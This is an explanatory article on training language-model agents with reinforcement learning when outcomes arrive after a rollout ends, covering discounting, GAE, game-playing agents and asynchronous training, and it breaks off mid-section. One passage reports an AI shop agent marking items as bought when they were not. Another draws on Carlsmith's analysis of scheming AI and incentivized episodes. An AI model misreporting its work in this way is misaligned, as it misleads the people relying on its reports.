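# Training language-model agents on outcomes that arrive after the rollout ends

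## What does it mean to train on an outcome that arrives after the rollout ends?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine-learning model by trial and error. The model acts, the result receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this to a child learning to ride a bicycle by falling and adjusting, without being taught the physics of balance. Developers now apply the method to language-model agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps by querying databases, running programs, sending messages or placing orders.

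The training algorithm needs a score for an attempt before it can adjust the model. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the score is ready in seconds. Other work takes much longer to show results. A buyer's choice of supplier may win or lose customers over a year, and a research direction may take even longer to prove worthwhile. To train an agent for such work, a developer has to either score the attempt before its real result is known or find a way to wait for that result.

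### How reinforcement learning changes an agent

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. For any given text, the weights determine the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An agent's action, such as an order to a supplier, is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of those tokens' probabilities. The model is therefore a policy, a rule that gives the probabilities of actions in each situation, or state. In practice, the state is whatever the agent has read and written so far. A rollout is one recorded attempt by the policy at a task, from first action to last.

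A reward is a number that scores an action or a whole rollout. The return is the total reward that follows from a given step $t$:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. It is usually 1 in training on tasks with checkable answers. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes this set-up for language agents. The only reward comes at the end of the rollout, so with $\gamma = 1$ the return from every step equals that reward.

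The value function $V(s)$ is the policy's expected return from state $s$. The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in that state and then follows the policy. The difference is the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. A positive advantage means that the action has a higher expected return than the policy's average from that state.

These pieces combine in the policy-gradient rule, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts at the centre of his account:

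$$\Delta\theta \propto A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action the agent took. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, is the direction of weight change that raises this probability fastest. If the action did better than expected, the advantage is positive and the update moves the weights in that direction, making the action more likely; if the advantage is negative, the update moves them the opposite way.

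The developer wants to increase the average total reward $R(\tau)$ over rollouts $\tau$. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of the world's responses to them. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the terms for the world's responses drop out of the gradient because they don't contain the weights. The gradient of the average reward is therefore the average of $R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. This method suits messy real tasks because the developer needs only recorded rollouts and one number for each, not a mathematical model of how customers or suppliers behave.

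That basic version is noisy, because a rollout may score well by luck. Subtracting a baseline, such as the value function, from the reward reduces the noise without changing the average update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does this without a learned value function. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard for agent training. The developer samples several rollouts of the same task, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a rollout then typically gets the same advantage, whether it was part of a sensible order or a foolish one.

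### A shop, thirty days and a year

Suppose an agent does the purchasing for a household goods shop. A rollout lasts thirty days. Each morning the agent checks the stock, the cash and the suppliers' prices, then places orders. The owner cares about the shop's profit over the twelve months after the agent's last order.

Suppose also that in one rollout the agent switches to a cheaper kettle supplier on day 12. Margins improve immediately. In the seventh month after the rollout, the kettles begin to fail, customers return them, and some of those customers do not come back. The table compares this rollout with three others from the same starting point, using invented profits and the advantages GRPO would compute from them.

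| Rollout | Profit by day 30 | Advantage from it | Profit over the next year | Advantage from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | −1.41 | $61,000 | +0.58 |
| B | $5,000 | 0 | $60,000 | +0.48 |
| C | $5,000 | 0 | $62,000 | +0.68 |
| D (cheap kettles) | $6,000 | +1.41 | $38,000 | −1.73 |

The update makes the kettle order more likely if the reward is the thirty-day profit and less likely if it is the year's profit. The algorithm works correctly in both cases, and only the reward differs.

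Agents already do work of this kind. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs runs a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden through AI agents, with sub-agents for procurement. The article, which relies largely on the company's co-founder, also describes a live trial with journalists in which the company's agent lost track of several orders, marked items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the deadline.

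A simulation provides better evidence on delayed effects. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put language models in charge of buying for a simulated produce wholesaler over 90 days. In some versions, restaurants that receive short deliveries cut their later orders, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls reduce their order volume by two-thirds. In 69 of 323 such runs by nine models, the agent wrote down the link between falling orders and its own shortfalls. In only 12 of those 69 did it also extend protection against shortfalls to all six restaurant and catering accounts within three days of the note. That count understates the agents' success a little because it leaves out those that set up full protection at the start, and the designers chose the size of the customer loss. Still, 13 of the 16 models that Bansal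 and colleagues ranked earned less on average than a fixed buying rule. Capable agents evidently do not handle slow consequences well by default, which is a reason to train them on those consequences.

Three durations in the shop are easy to confuse. The rollout length is thirty days. The resolution lag, the time from the end of a rollout until its real outcome is known, is a year. The time between weight updates depends on the developer's machines and schedule. If it were an hour, the developer could make 8,760 updates during one resolution lag, and the policy that bought the kettles would be thousands of versions old by the time the year's profit was known.

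If the developer instead delayed every update until the outcome was known, each update would take 395 days. Lambert describes training runs of thousands or even millions of batches, with updates between them. At 395 days each, a thousand updates would take more than a thousand years. Running more shops in parallel would give the developer more rollouts for each update but would not shorten the wait.

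### Two meanings of "episode"

Reinforcement learning texts often call the unit of training an episode, but the word can mean two things, and the difference matters when outcomes arrive late. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming stretch of activity, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that the developer rewards at the end and has decided to call an episode. The incentivized episode is the span of time containing the consequences that training directly pressures the model to optimize. The developer chooses the intuitive episode but can be wrong about the incentivized one, because it depends on how the training updates are produced.

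If every rollout starts in a fresh copy of the shop and the reward is the profit by day 30, the episode and the period the reward covers both last thirty days, counting from the first order. If the developer instead calls each trading day an episode but still applies the month's profit to every order in the month, the reward behind each update covers thirty days even though an episode is only one day long.

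The episode a developer has in mind can also be longer than the one training incentivizes. A developer might speak of "year-long episodes" because the owner wants the year's profit. But Carlsmith points out that if training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because no update can respond to anything that happens after the last one. Such a run therefore cannot train on kettles that fail in the seventh month after a rollout, whatever the developer calls the episode.

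The case is harder when one rollout affects the next. Suppose the agent works in a single real shop, so February begins with the stock and supplier relations left from January. The developer records each month as a separate episode. Does training still push the agent to give up profit in January to improve February's results?

Carlsmith discusses a simpler version in which, each day, an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Under the plain policy-gradient rule, agents learn to take the point. He was unsure why this should hold in general, since an agent that inherits 10 points scores unusually high that day, and the update might reinforce whatever policy led to that score. Under the plain rule, the inherited points add nothing to the update on average, because they do not depend on what the agent does that day and so act like the baselines described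 above.

Other training methods behave differently. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test of this type, in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self and only the present round's reward is supposed to count. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward that each action brings, sometimes failed by learning to cooperate. In results that Carlsmith reprints, three agents learned to defect and two cooperated almost 90% of the time. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that an agent that mostly cooperates is usually in a round that follows cooperation, so the points it inherits from the previous round inflate its estimate for cooperating.

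Krueger and colleagues also found failures with population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A shop developer could accidentally do something similar by running twenty copies of the agent for six months and keeping the one with the best June. That selection favours copies that sacrificed spring profits to build up June, even if every update used only its own month's results. Carlsmith expects such outer selection to be much weaker than the pressure from the updates themselves, though this depends on the details. In the prisoner's-dilemma test, rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment removed the incentive, since no learner stayed to benefit from its earlier actions. Rotation did not work well in the paper's simulation of content recommendation, so starting each rollout in a different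 shop is a sensible precaution but may not remove the incentive.

### Waiting for the outcome, or replacing it

Developers can respond to a long resolution lag in two broad ways. They can arrange for the outcome to happen, in reality or in simulation, before they compute the reward. Or they can reward something that is available now.

Several methods belong to the waiting approach:

- Extending the rollout keeps the agent at work until more of the consequences have arrived.
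- Reward backfilling stores the finished rollout and attaches its reward once the real outcome is known, while other training goes on.
- Simulation plays out the following months in a computer model of the shop, in far less time than they would take.
- Credit assignment, which all of these need, works out which of the agent's earlier actions contributed to the late result.

The methods that replace the outcome differ in what they put in its place:

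- A learned critic estimates the value function, and its prediction for the state of the shop on day 30 takes the place of rewards not yet observed. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), which develops a critic for language agents, asks whether such scores reliably rank alternative actions, a stricter standard than predicting returns well in aggregate.
- A predicted-outcome reward pays the agent, when the rollout ends, according to a person's or a model's forecast of the year's profit.
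- A milestone reward pays for an intermediate result or measured progress, such as a lower rate of returned goods by day 30.

Real systems mix the two. The wholesale simulation of Bansal and colleagues runs for 90 simulated days before grading, but customers lost near the end would cost the business money after day 90. The grader therefore deducts an estimate of the demand lost over the following 28 days. The designers of any simulation that ends have to estimate what would happen afterward or ignore it.

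The approaches differ in whether the weight update depends causally on what the action later brought about. Suppose two worlds are identical up to day 30, but the cheap kettles fail in month seven in one and last in the other. A developer who waits for the year's profit makes different updates in the two worlds. A developer who bases the reward on a day-30 forecast, a critic's prediction on that day, or a milestone reached by then makes the same update in both, because the worlds have not yet diverged.

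Training in a simulator meets the condition only for simulated outcomes. The update depends on what the order did to the simulated shop, so if the designers left out faulty kettles, training will never penalize the agent for ordering them, no matter how many months it simulates.

Carlsmith's definition includes this causal condition. An update counts as sensitive to a consequence only if the consequence occurs first and then influences the update. He concedes that the distinction is less clear for predictions, since a perfect forecast would produce the same updates as waiting for the outcome, only earlier. He still excludes predictions, so an agent rewarded on day 30 based on a forecast of the year's profit has an incentivized episode of at most thirty days. This limit describes what the updates respond to, and the model might still develop goals that extend over the whole year.

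A forecast draws on real outcomes, but only those of earlier decisions. A forecaster trained on the records of shops that bought bad kettles may give the order on day 12 a lower score. If the agent finds a way to raise the thirty-day figures that no past buyer tried, the forecaster has no record of how it turns out, and the agent is rewarded months before anyone learns the result.

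## How far ahead do discount factors make an agent look?

The discount factor γ multiplies a reward *k* steps away by $\gamma^k$, so a value below 1 shrinks distant rewards even when they arrive inside the rollout. No value of γ can give weight to a reward that the training run never records.

### Turning a discount factor into days

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, expresses the discount factor γ as a length of time. It is the sum of the weights on all rewards, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ An agent that earns a dollar at every step forever therefore has the same discounted return as one that earns an undiscounted dollar at every step for $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps and then nothing. A reward that far away has a weight of about 0.37 when γ is close to 1.

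The half-life is the delay at which a reward's weight falls to one half. Solving $\gamma^k = 0.5$ gives $k = \ln(0.5)/\ln(\gamma)$, which is roughly 0.69 of the effective horizon when γ is close to 1. Some papers report the half-life and others report the effective horizon, so comparing two systems requires checking which one each paper uses.

The purchasing agent acts once a day, so a half-life of one year requires $\gamma = 0.5^{1/365}$, or about 0.998. To see how the choice of $\gamma$ affects the kettle order, suppose the developer could record the shop's profit for the whole year. The cheap kettles earned $1,000 more than rollout B by day 30 and $22,000 less over the following year. For simplicity, assume the gain arrives immediately and the whole loss 270 days later.

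| γ per day | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight after 270 days | What the $22,000 loss counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 days | 34 days | 0.004 | $94 |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 69 days | 0.066 | $1,459 |
| 0.998 | 500 days | 346 days | 0.582 | $12,813 |
| 1 | no limit | none | 1 | $22,000 |

With γ at 0.98, the $1,000 gain outweighs the loss, so training makes the order more likely. At 0.99, the loss slightly outweighs the gain, so training makes the order less likely. The switch happens at a γ of about 0.989, and a developer couldn't tell from that number alone that the shop's kettle order depends on it.

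The size of a step matters as much as γ. If the agent writes 2,000 tokens a day and the training code discounts every token, a γ of 0.998 has a half-life of 346 tokens, about a sixth of one day's work. A one-year half-life would need a γ of about 0.99999905.

### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

In the late 2010s two game-playing systems learned from rewards thousands of steps away, and their developers handled the discount in opposite ways.

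OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a team video game with matches of about 45 minutes. It chose an action every fourth frame, or every 0.133 seconds, for a total of about 20,000 actions per match. OpenAI (2018), announcing an early version, reported gradually raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during a training run. The first value has a half-life of 346 steps, or 46 seconds of play, and the second about 2,310 steps, or five minutes. OpenAI noted that the longest half-life in the paper introducing proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train OpenAI Five, was half a second.

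The version that beat the world champions had a longer horizon. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the effective horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds (14 minutes) of game time over the project. The longer horizon corresponds to a γ of about 0.99984, the value that *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) also gives. At that setting, a reward at the end of a 45-minute match has a weight of about 0.04 at the opening move. At 0.998, the weight would have been about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which no training run could distinguish from zero.

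To test the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues resumed training a skilled agent, first trained at 180 seconds (γ = 0.9993), with several different horizons, including the original as a baseline. Longer horizons raised the win rate against the starting agent, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank at the longest horizons. They concluded that the algorithm could assign credit accurately over that span.

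Two things limit what this result shows. First, the same team later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues list the step from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that proved unimportant. Second, the agents did not have to learn from the final result alone, since the reward included kills, resources gathered and similar signals during the game. When OpenAI rewarded only wins and losses in a simpler one-against-one version, training was about ten times slower and reached a skill rating of 70, compared with 90 for its best agent.

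DeepMind's AlphaStar, a 2019 system for the strategy game StarCraft II, did without the discount. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, undiscounted, so that the return would match the real goal of winning. A match takes around ten minutes and thousands of actions, and random play is very unlikely to produce the long sequence of steps that a new strategy requires. AlphaStar needed a good deal of help to learn from so sparse a reward:

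- The policy first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. During reinforcement learning it paid a penalty for drifting away from the imitating policy, and in some games it earned extra rewards for following a human player's build order. In small-scale comparisons, the agent with all this human data reached a rating of 1,540, and one with none reached 149.
- During training the critic received the opponent's observations as well as the player's own. This raised the average win rate in another comparison from 22% to 82%.
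- One of the update rules followed the real return only while the critic rated the next actions as at least average. At the first worse action it switched to the critic's prediction, so that a late blunder did not count against an earlier good move. Adding this rule raised the win rate from 73% to 82%.
- The agents practised against a large population of current and past versions, some of which trained specifically to exploit weaknesses.

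The finished system ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. These aids solved the problem of distant rewards, which remained after the discount was removed.

AlphaStar's return was undiscounted but stopped at the end of the match, so it covered about ten minutes, less than the 14-minute effective horizon of OpenAI Five's discounted return. Neither project faced a resolution lag, because the result of a game is known as soon as it ends.

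### Why language-model training usually sets γ to 1

Language-model developers have mostly followed AlphaStar in not discounting future rewards (γ = 1). *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes this setting as common in this kind of training, and ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) omits γ from its formulas for this reason.

Language-model training usually sets the discount factor γ to 1 because the usual reward is a single score at the end, and the developer wants a correct answer whether it takes a thousand tokens or ten thousand. With a per-token discount of 0.999, the reward for a correct answer would have a weight of 0.37 at the first token of the shorter response and 0.00005 at the first token of the longer one. The discount would favour short responses so strongly that hard problems, which need long reasoning, would contribute almost nothing to what the model learns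 at early tokens. With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 or 0, the value function is also the probability that the policy will succeed from the current state.

The mathematical case for discounting is strongest when a task has no end, since an undiscounted sum of endless rewards can be infinite. But language-agent rollouts do end, often at a limit the developer sets. For example, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) limited its coding agent to 300 turns and 128,000 tokens.

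An undiscounted return gives full weight to everything up to such a limit and none to anything after it. If the shop's reward is the profit by day 30, a dollar earned on day 30 counts as much as one earned on day 1, and a dollar earned on day 31 doesn't count. A developer who wants to train the agent on later consequences has to make the reward cover more time, because γ is already at its maximum.

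### The second horizon, λ

Training methods that use a critic have another setting that decides how far back a final reward reaches. It starts from the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The temporal-difference error is the change in the critic's prediction over one step, plus any reward received in that step. Suppose the critic predicts a final profit of $5,000 on the morning of day 12 and $5,300 the next morning. With γ = 1 and no reward in between, the error for day 12's order is +$300. The order went better than the critic predicted, so training should make it somewhat more likely.

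One such error depends entirely on the critic's accuracy. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced, adds up the errors of all later steps with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here *T* is the last step and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the first error counts, so the estimate has little noise but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate is correct on average however bad the critic is, but it includes the noise from all the later steps. Raising λ from 0 to 1 makes the estimate depend less on the critic's accuracy but adds noise.

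Rearranging the sum shows what λ does to a late reward. With γ = 1 and a single reward *R* at the end,

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{T-t} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1} V(s_{t+l}) - V(s_t)$$

The weights on *R* and on the later predictions add up to 1. With λ = 0.95, a common choice, the real reward has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, for a token 100 steps before the end. The critic's predictions have the other 99.4%, and the next 20 predictions carry nearly two-thirds of the total weight. By the same formula as before, the effective horizon of λ is 20 steps.

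OpenAI Five used λ = 0.95 as well. Its discount factor gave it a horizon of 14 minutes, but an observed reward directly affected the training of only about the previous 20 steps, or 2.7 seconds of play. For later rewards, training relied on the critic's estimates, which is called bootstrapping. The final reward can still shape early actions if the critic has learned from earlier games which situations tend to end well. A λ below 1 therefore makes training on the early part of a long rollout depend on the critic's accuracy, but unlike a low γ, it doesn't shorten the span of outcomes that training can reward.

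*VAPO* identifies a further problem when the same λ also sets the critic's training targets. In long responses, those targets then consist almost entirely of the critic's earlier predictions and barely reflect the real outcome. Following earlier work, *VAPO* trains the critic with λ = 1 and keeps a lower λ for the policy. The problem can be hard to notice. When Qi and colleagues trained a critic on targets computed with λ = 0.99, the usual measure of its fit rose rapidly to nearly perfect because the targets were built from the critic's own output, but the policy's training remained unstable.

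For the policy, *VAPO* makes λ depend on the length *l* of the response. It sets the sum of the weights, $1/(1-\lambda)$, equal to $\alpha l$, which gives

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The constant α sets the horizon as a fraction of the response length. Qi and colleagues point out that the final reward's weight at the first token is therefore about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any length. The table gives this weight for the values of α in three recent recipes and for two fixed values of λ.

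| Setting | Weight at the first of 100 tokens | Weight at the first of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.95 | 0.006 | effectively 0 |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.37 | effectively 0 |
| α = 0.05 (*VAPO*) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| α = 0.4 (Qi and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| α = 1.5 (Hou and colleagues) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

When λ adapts to the response length, α determines how much of the final reward reaches the first token directly. With *VAPO*'s α, the horizon is a twentieth of the response, so credit for the opening tokens still comes entirely from the critic. With the α that Hou and colleagues chose for tool-using agents, 1.5, the horizon is one and a half times the response. In the shop, thirty days at 2,000 tokens a day make 60,000 tokens, and the order on day 12 comes about 36,000 tokens before the end. The final profit then has a direct weight of about 0.67 in that order's advantage with α =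 1.5, and a negligible weight with λ fixed at 0.95.

Hou and colleagues also changed what counts as a step. An agent's record alternates between text it wrote and text its tools returned, such as the contents of a file. Their version of GAE skips the tools' text, going from the last token of one action to the first token of the next. This was meant to keep noise from that text out of the advantages, but it also means that a long tool output no longer uses up the horizon.

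There is stronger evidence that a fixed λ can fail than there is for which λ is best. Qi and colleagues compared three settings on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on a separate mathematics competition fell after an early peak. With λ = 1, learning was slower but that accuracy did not fall, and α = 0.4 gave the best compromise. These problems each took a single response, and the best compromise may differ for an agent that works for hundreds of turns. GRPO has no critic, so it does not require this choice, but it is noisier.

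### Is the discount only a way to reduce noise?

A developer might pick γ = 0.98 for the shop without caring any less about next year. On this argument, the discount is there to reduce noise in the updates, and the trained model need not come to prefer early rewards. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* gives the argument some support, since it treats both γ and λ as settings that trade bias against variance.

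Discounting does reduce noise. Suppose each of 20,000 steps adds an independent random amount to the reward, with the same variance at every step. The variance of the undiscounted return is then 20,000 times that of one step, while with γ = 0.998 it is only about 250 times. The variance can be larger in real rollouts, because later actions depend on earlier ones. *From Outcomes to Actions* notes that a correct action can receive very different final returns depending on what the agent does afterwards, and that this variance can grow exponentially with the horizon.

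Unlike the other ways of reducing noise, a γ below 1 changes the average update even with a perfect critic and unlimited data. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, and a λ below 1 changes it only where the critic is inaccurate. At a γ of 0.98, whatever the developer's reason for choosing it, the kettle order has a positive advantage on average, so collecting more rollouts only makes training push towards it more reliably.

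OpenAI Five partly supports this. The agents improved when training resumed with a longer horizon, which suggests that the 180-second horizon had discouraged moves whose benefits came later. If the discount had only been suppressing noise, lengthening the horizon should have made the updates noisier and the agents no better.

Training with a discount factor may not give the agent a time preference. The policy never receives γ as an input, and γ only affects which actions training makes more likely. If every order that pays within weeks also pays over the year, γ = 0.98 and γ = 1 favour the same orders. Even if an agent buys the cheap kettles, it might have only a habit of taking the lowest quote rather than a general preference for early money.

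The available evidence about OpenAI Five's play doesn't settle how far ahead the agent looked. OpenAI observed in 2018 that the agent gave up gold in the short term to gain control of the map, and took this as a sign that it was optimizing over a long horizon. A patient agent might do this, but so might one that had learned that map control is valuable. Berner and colleagues trained small add-on networks to predict, from the agent's internal state, whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In one recorded match, the predictions rose as two heroes attacked a tower and fell to zero when opponents chased them away. The internal state therefore carried information about future events, but this doesn't establish how much weight the agent gave them.

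A more direct test would vary γ alone. The developer could train two copies of the shop agent on a full year of recorded profits, one with γ = 0.98 per day and the other with γ = 0.998, and then offer each an unfamiliar choice between a $1,000 rebate today and a larger one in 180 days. If the agents had adopted their discounts as general preferences, the first would wait only for a rebate above about $38,000, and the second for one above about $1,430. If both started choosing the later rebate at the same amount, the discount would have shaped their buying habits without becoming a preference about time. An agent trained with γ = 1 on thirty-day profits, if it had absorbed its training return exactly, would give full weight to a rebate that arrives on day 30 and none to one that arrives on day 31.

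## How long can developers keep a training rollout running?

The most direct way to make a reward cover more time is to run the agent for longer. If the household goods shop's rollout lasted a year instead of thirty days, the agent would still be placing orders when customers returned the first kettles. But longer rollouts delay training updates or make them use old data, and they produce fewer results for the same amount of work.

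### Why long rollouts leave hardware idle

In synchronous training, the current policy generates a batch of rollouts, the trainer computes an update from the batch, and the next batch starts with the new weights. Every rollout comes from the latest policy, as the policy-gradient rule assumes, but the trainer cannot start until the slowest rollout in the batch has ended.

Conference slides for *AReaL*, a training system from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, give the example of a batch in which most rollouts take ten minutes and one takes two hours. If sixteen processors run one rollout each, fifteen sit idle for 110 minutes, and only 14% of the total processor time is used. GRPO adds another wait because it can't compute a finished rollout's advantage until the rest of the group has finished. Hou and colleagues avoid that wait by training on single rollouts with a critic.

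### Training while rollouts are still running

With pipelining, some processors generate the next batch while others train on the last one. This has a small drawback even when every rollout is short. *KnitTrans* (2026) points out that the trainer changes the weights while the next batch is being generated, so that batch is already one version old when training on it begins.

Moonshot AI used partial rollouts to handle the slowest attempts when it trained Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model, in 2025. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi's training system limits how much text a rollout can add in one training step, stores unfinished work, and resumes it in a later step with the newer weights. This made reinforcement learning practical with contexts of 128,000 tokens.

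*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) removed the alternation between generating and training altogether. Three-quarters of its processors generate rollouts continuously, and the rest train whenever enough finished rollouts have accumulated. When new weights arrive, the generating processors stop partway through a rollout, discard their stored calculations on the earlier text, redo them with the new weights and continue. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, 250 training steps took 14.8 hours, against 41.0 hours for a synchronous version of the same system. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was about 42% with both versions.

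Later systems differ mainly in what they do with unfinished rollouts when the weights change. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific agent model, describes pausing them once enough others have finished to fill a batch, then resuming them where they stopped. The search agent in *Iris* (2026) resumes from its last completed request. The scheduler in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each processor finish its current small batch before loading new weights, so no rollout uses more than one version of the weights.

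All of these methods keep processors busy. None of them makes a rollout finish sooner, and the policy changes in the meantime.

### Policy lag and how to correct for it

Policy lag is the number of weight updates between the policy that produced a rollout and the current policy. It matters because the current policy may act differently from the old one. The agent that bought the cheap kettles may have chosen them 10% of the time, while the current policy would choose them 2% of the time. An update that ignores this difference gives the kettle order five times the influence it should have.

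Importance weighting corrects for the difference by multiplying each action's contribution by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The kettle order gets a weight of 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. An exact correction for a whole rollout is the product of all its tokens' ratios, which quickly becomes unusable. If the agent writes 2,000 tokens a day for 14 days and the current policy gives each token a probability 0.1% higher than the old policy did, the product is about 1.4 trillion.

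Developers therefore usually weight each token separately and cap large weights. This keeps the updates manageable but makes the correction approximate. A token's ratio accounts for how likely the current policy is to place this order in this situation, but not for how likely it is to reach the situation. After two weeks of different decisions, the shop might look quite different.

Fu and colleagues also changed PPO, which limits each update by ignoring any gain from moving an action's probability outside a narrow band. In ordinary PPO the band is centred on the policy that generated the data. With old data, this holds the model close to an older and worse version of itself. Their objective centres the band on $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, the policy just before the current update, and uses a separate weight to correct for the age of the data:

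$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\min\!\big(u_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(u_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big), \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being updated and ε is half the width of the band. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy after 250 steps under different limits on lag.

| Maximum lag | Ordinary PPO | With the changed objective |
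|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

The correction works well up to a lag of about eight steps and less well beyond that. Even with no limit on lag, the model finished above the 29.3% it started from, so it still learned something from very old data. But the run lasted only 250 steps, so no rollout could be older than that, and each rollout was a single answer of at most 32,000 tokens.

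AReaL enforces its limit when a rollout starts. If $N_r$ is the number of rollouts started so far, $B$ the batch size, $i$ the current version and η the permitted lag, the system starts another rollout only while

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_r - 1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

The left side is the number of the batch that the newest rollout would join if the trainer used rollouts in order. An unusually slow rollout can still miss its batch. *RollArt* (2025) describes a stricter system that checks the lag at every step and aborts any rollout that exceeds the limit. With a limit of one, its training steps took less than half as long as those of its synchronous baseline. That rule suits tasks where a few rollouts run long, but it would abort every rollout if they all lasted for weeks.

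### Generation staleness and waiting staleness

A rollout can become outdated while the agent is still working or afterwards, while it waits for the trainer. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, separate the two:

$$\bar{k} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c - v_t)}_{\text{generation staleness}} + \underbrace{(j - c)}_{\text{waiting staleness}}$$

The rollout has $T$ tokens, and $v_t$ is the policy version that generated token $t$. The trainer has reached version $c$ when the rollout ends and version $j$ when it uses the rollout.

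When the PACE researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems, the generating processors produced rollouts faster than the trainer could use them. Finished rollouts accumulated, so waiting staleness grew while generation staleness stayed fairly steady. Their method discards surplus rollouts when too many accumulate, starting with the stalest. It gives less weight to generation staleness where the updated policy still assigns similar probabilities to the text already written. Without this discount, the method would tend to discard the longest rollouts, which often come from the hardest problems.

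Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.1% for synchronous training, 36.3% for asynchronous training without the filter and 41.3% with it. Asynchrony lowered accuracy much more when a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, solved problems over several turns by running code. There, synchronous training reached 45.1%, unfiltered asynchronous training 29.2% and PACE 47.9%. In a timing comparison on six processors, a synchronous step took 97 seconds and a PACE step took 28.

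For the shop, almost all the lag would be generation staleness, which developers can't remove by changing how they manage finished rollouts. Loading new weights during the rollout helps somewhat, because if the agent writes at a steady pace and always uses the latest version, the average token is half as outdated at the end as it would be under a single version. But the tokens that placed the first day's orders are just as outdated, and the results of those orders now depend on how hundreds of later versions handled the stock.

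### Does a smaller learning rate make old data safe?

Lag is measured in updates, and each update changes the policy less when the learning rate is lower. A developer might therefore hope to tolerate a long lag by lowering the learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how lag and learning rate interact on tasks with automatically checked answers. The researchers trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters using plain GRPO, with no additional correction for old data. The copy of the model that generated rollouts received new weights once every $S$ updates, so its lag rose from 0 to $S-1$ and then reset.

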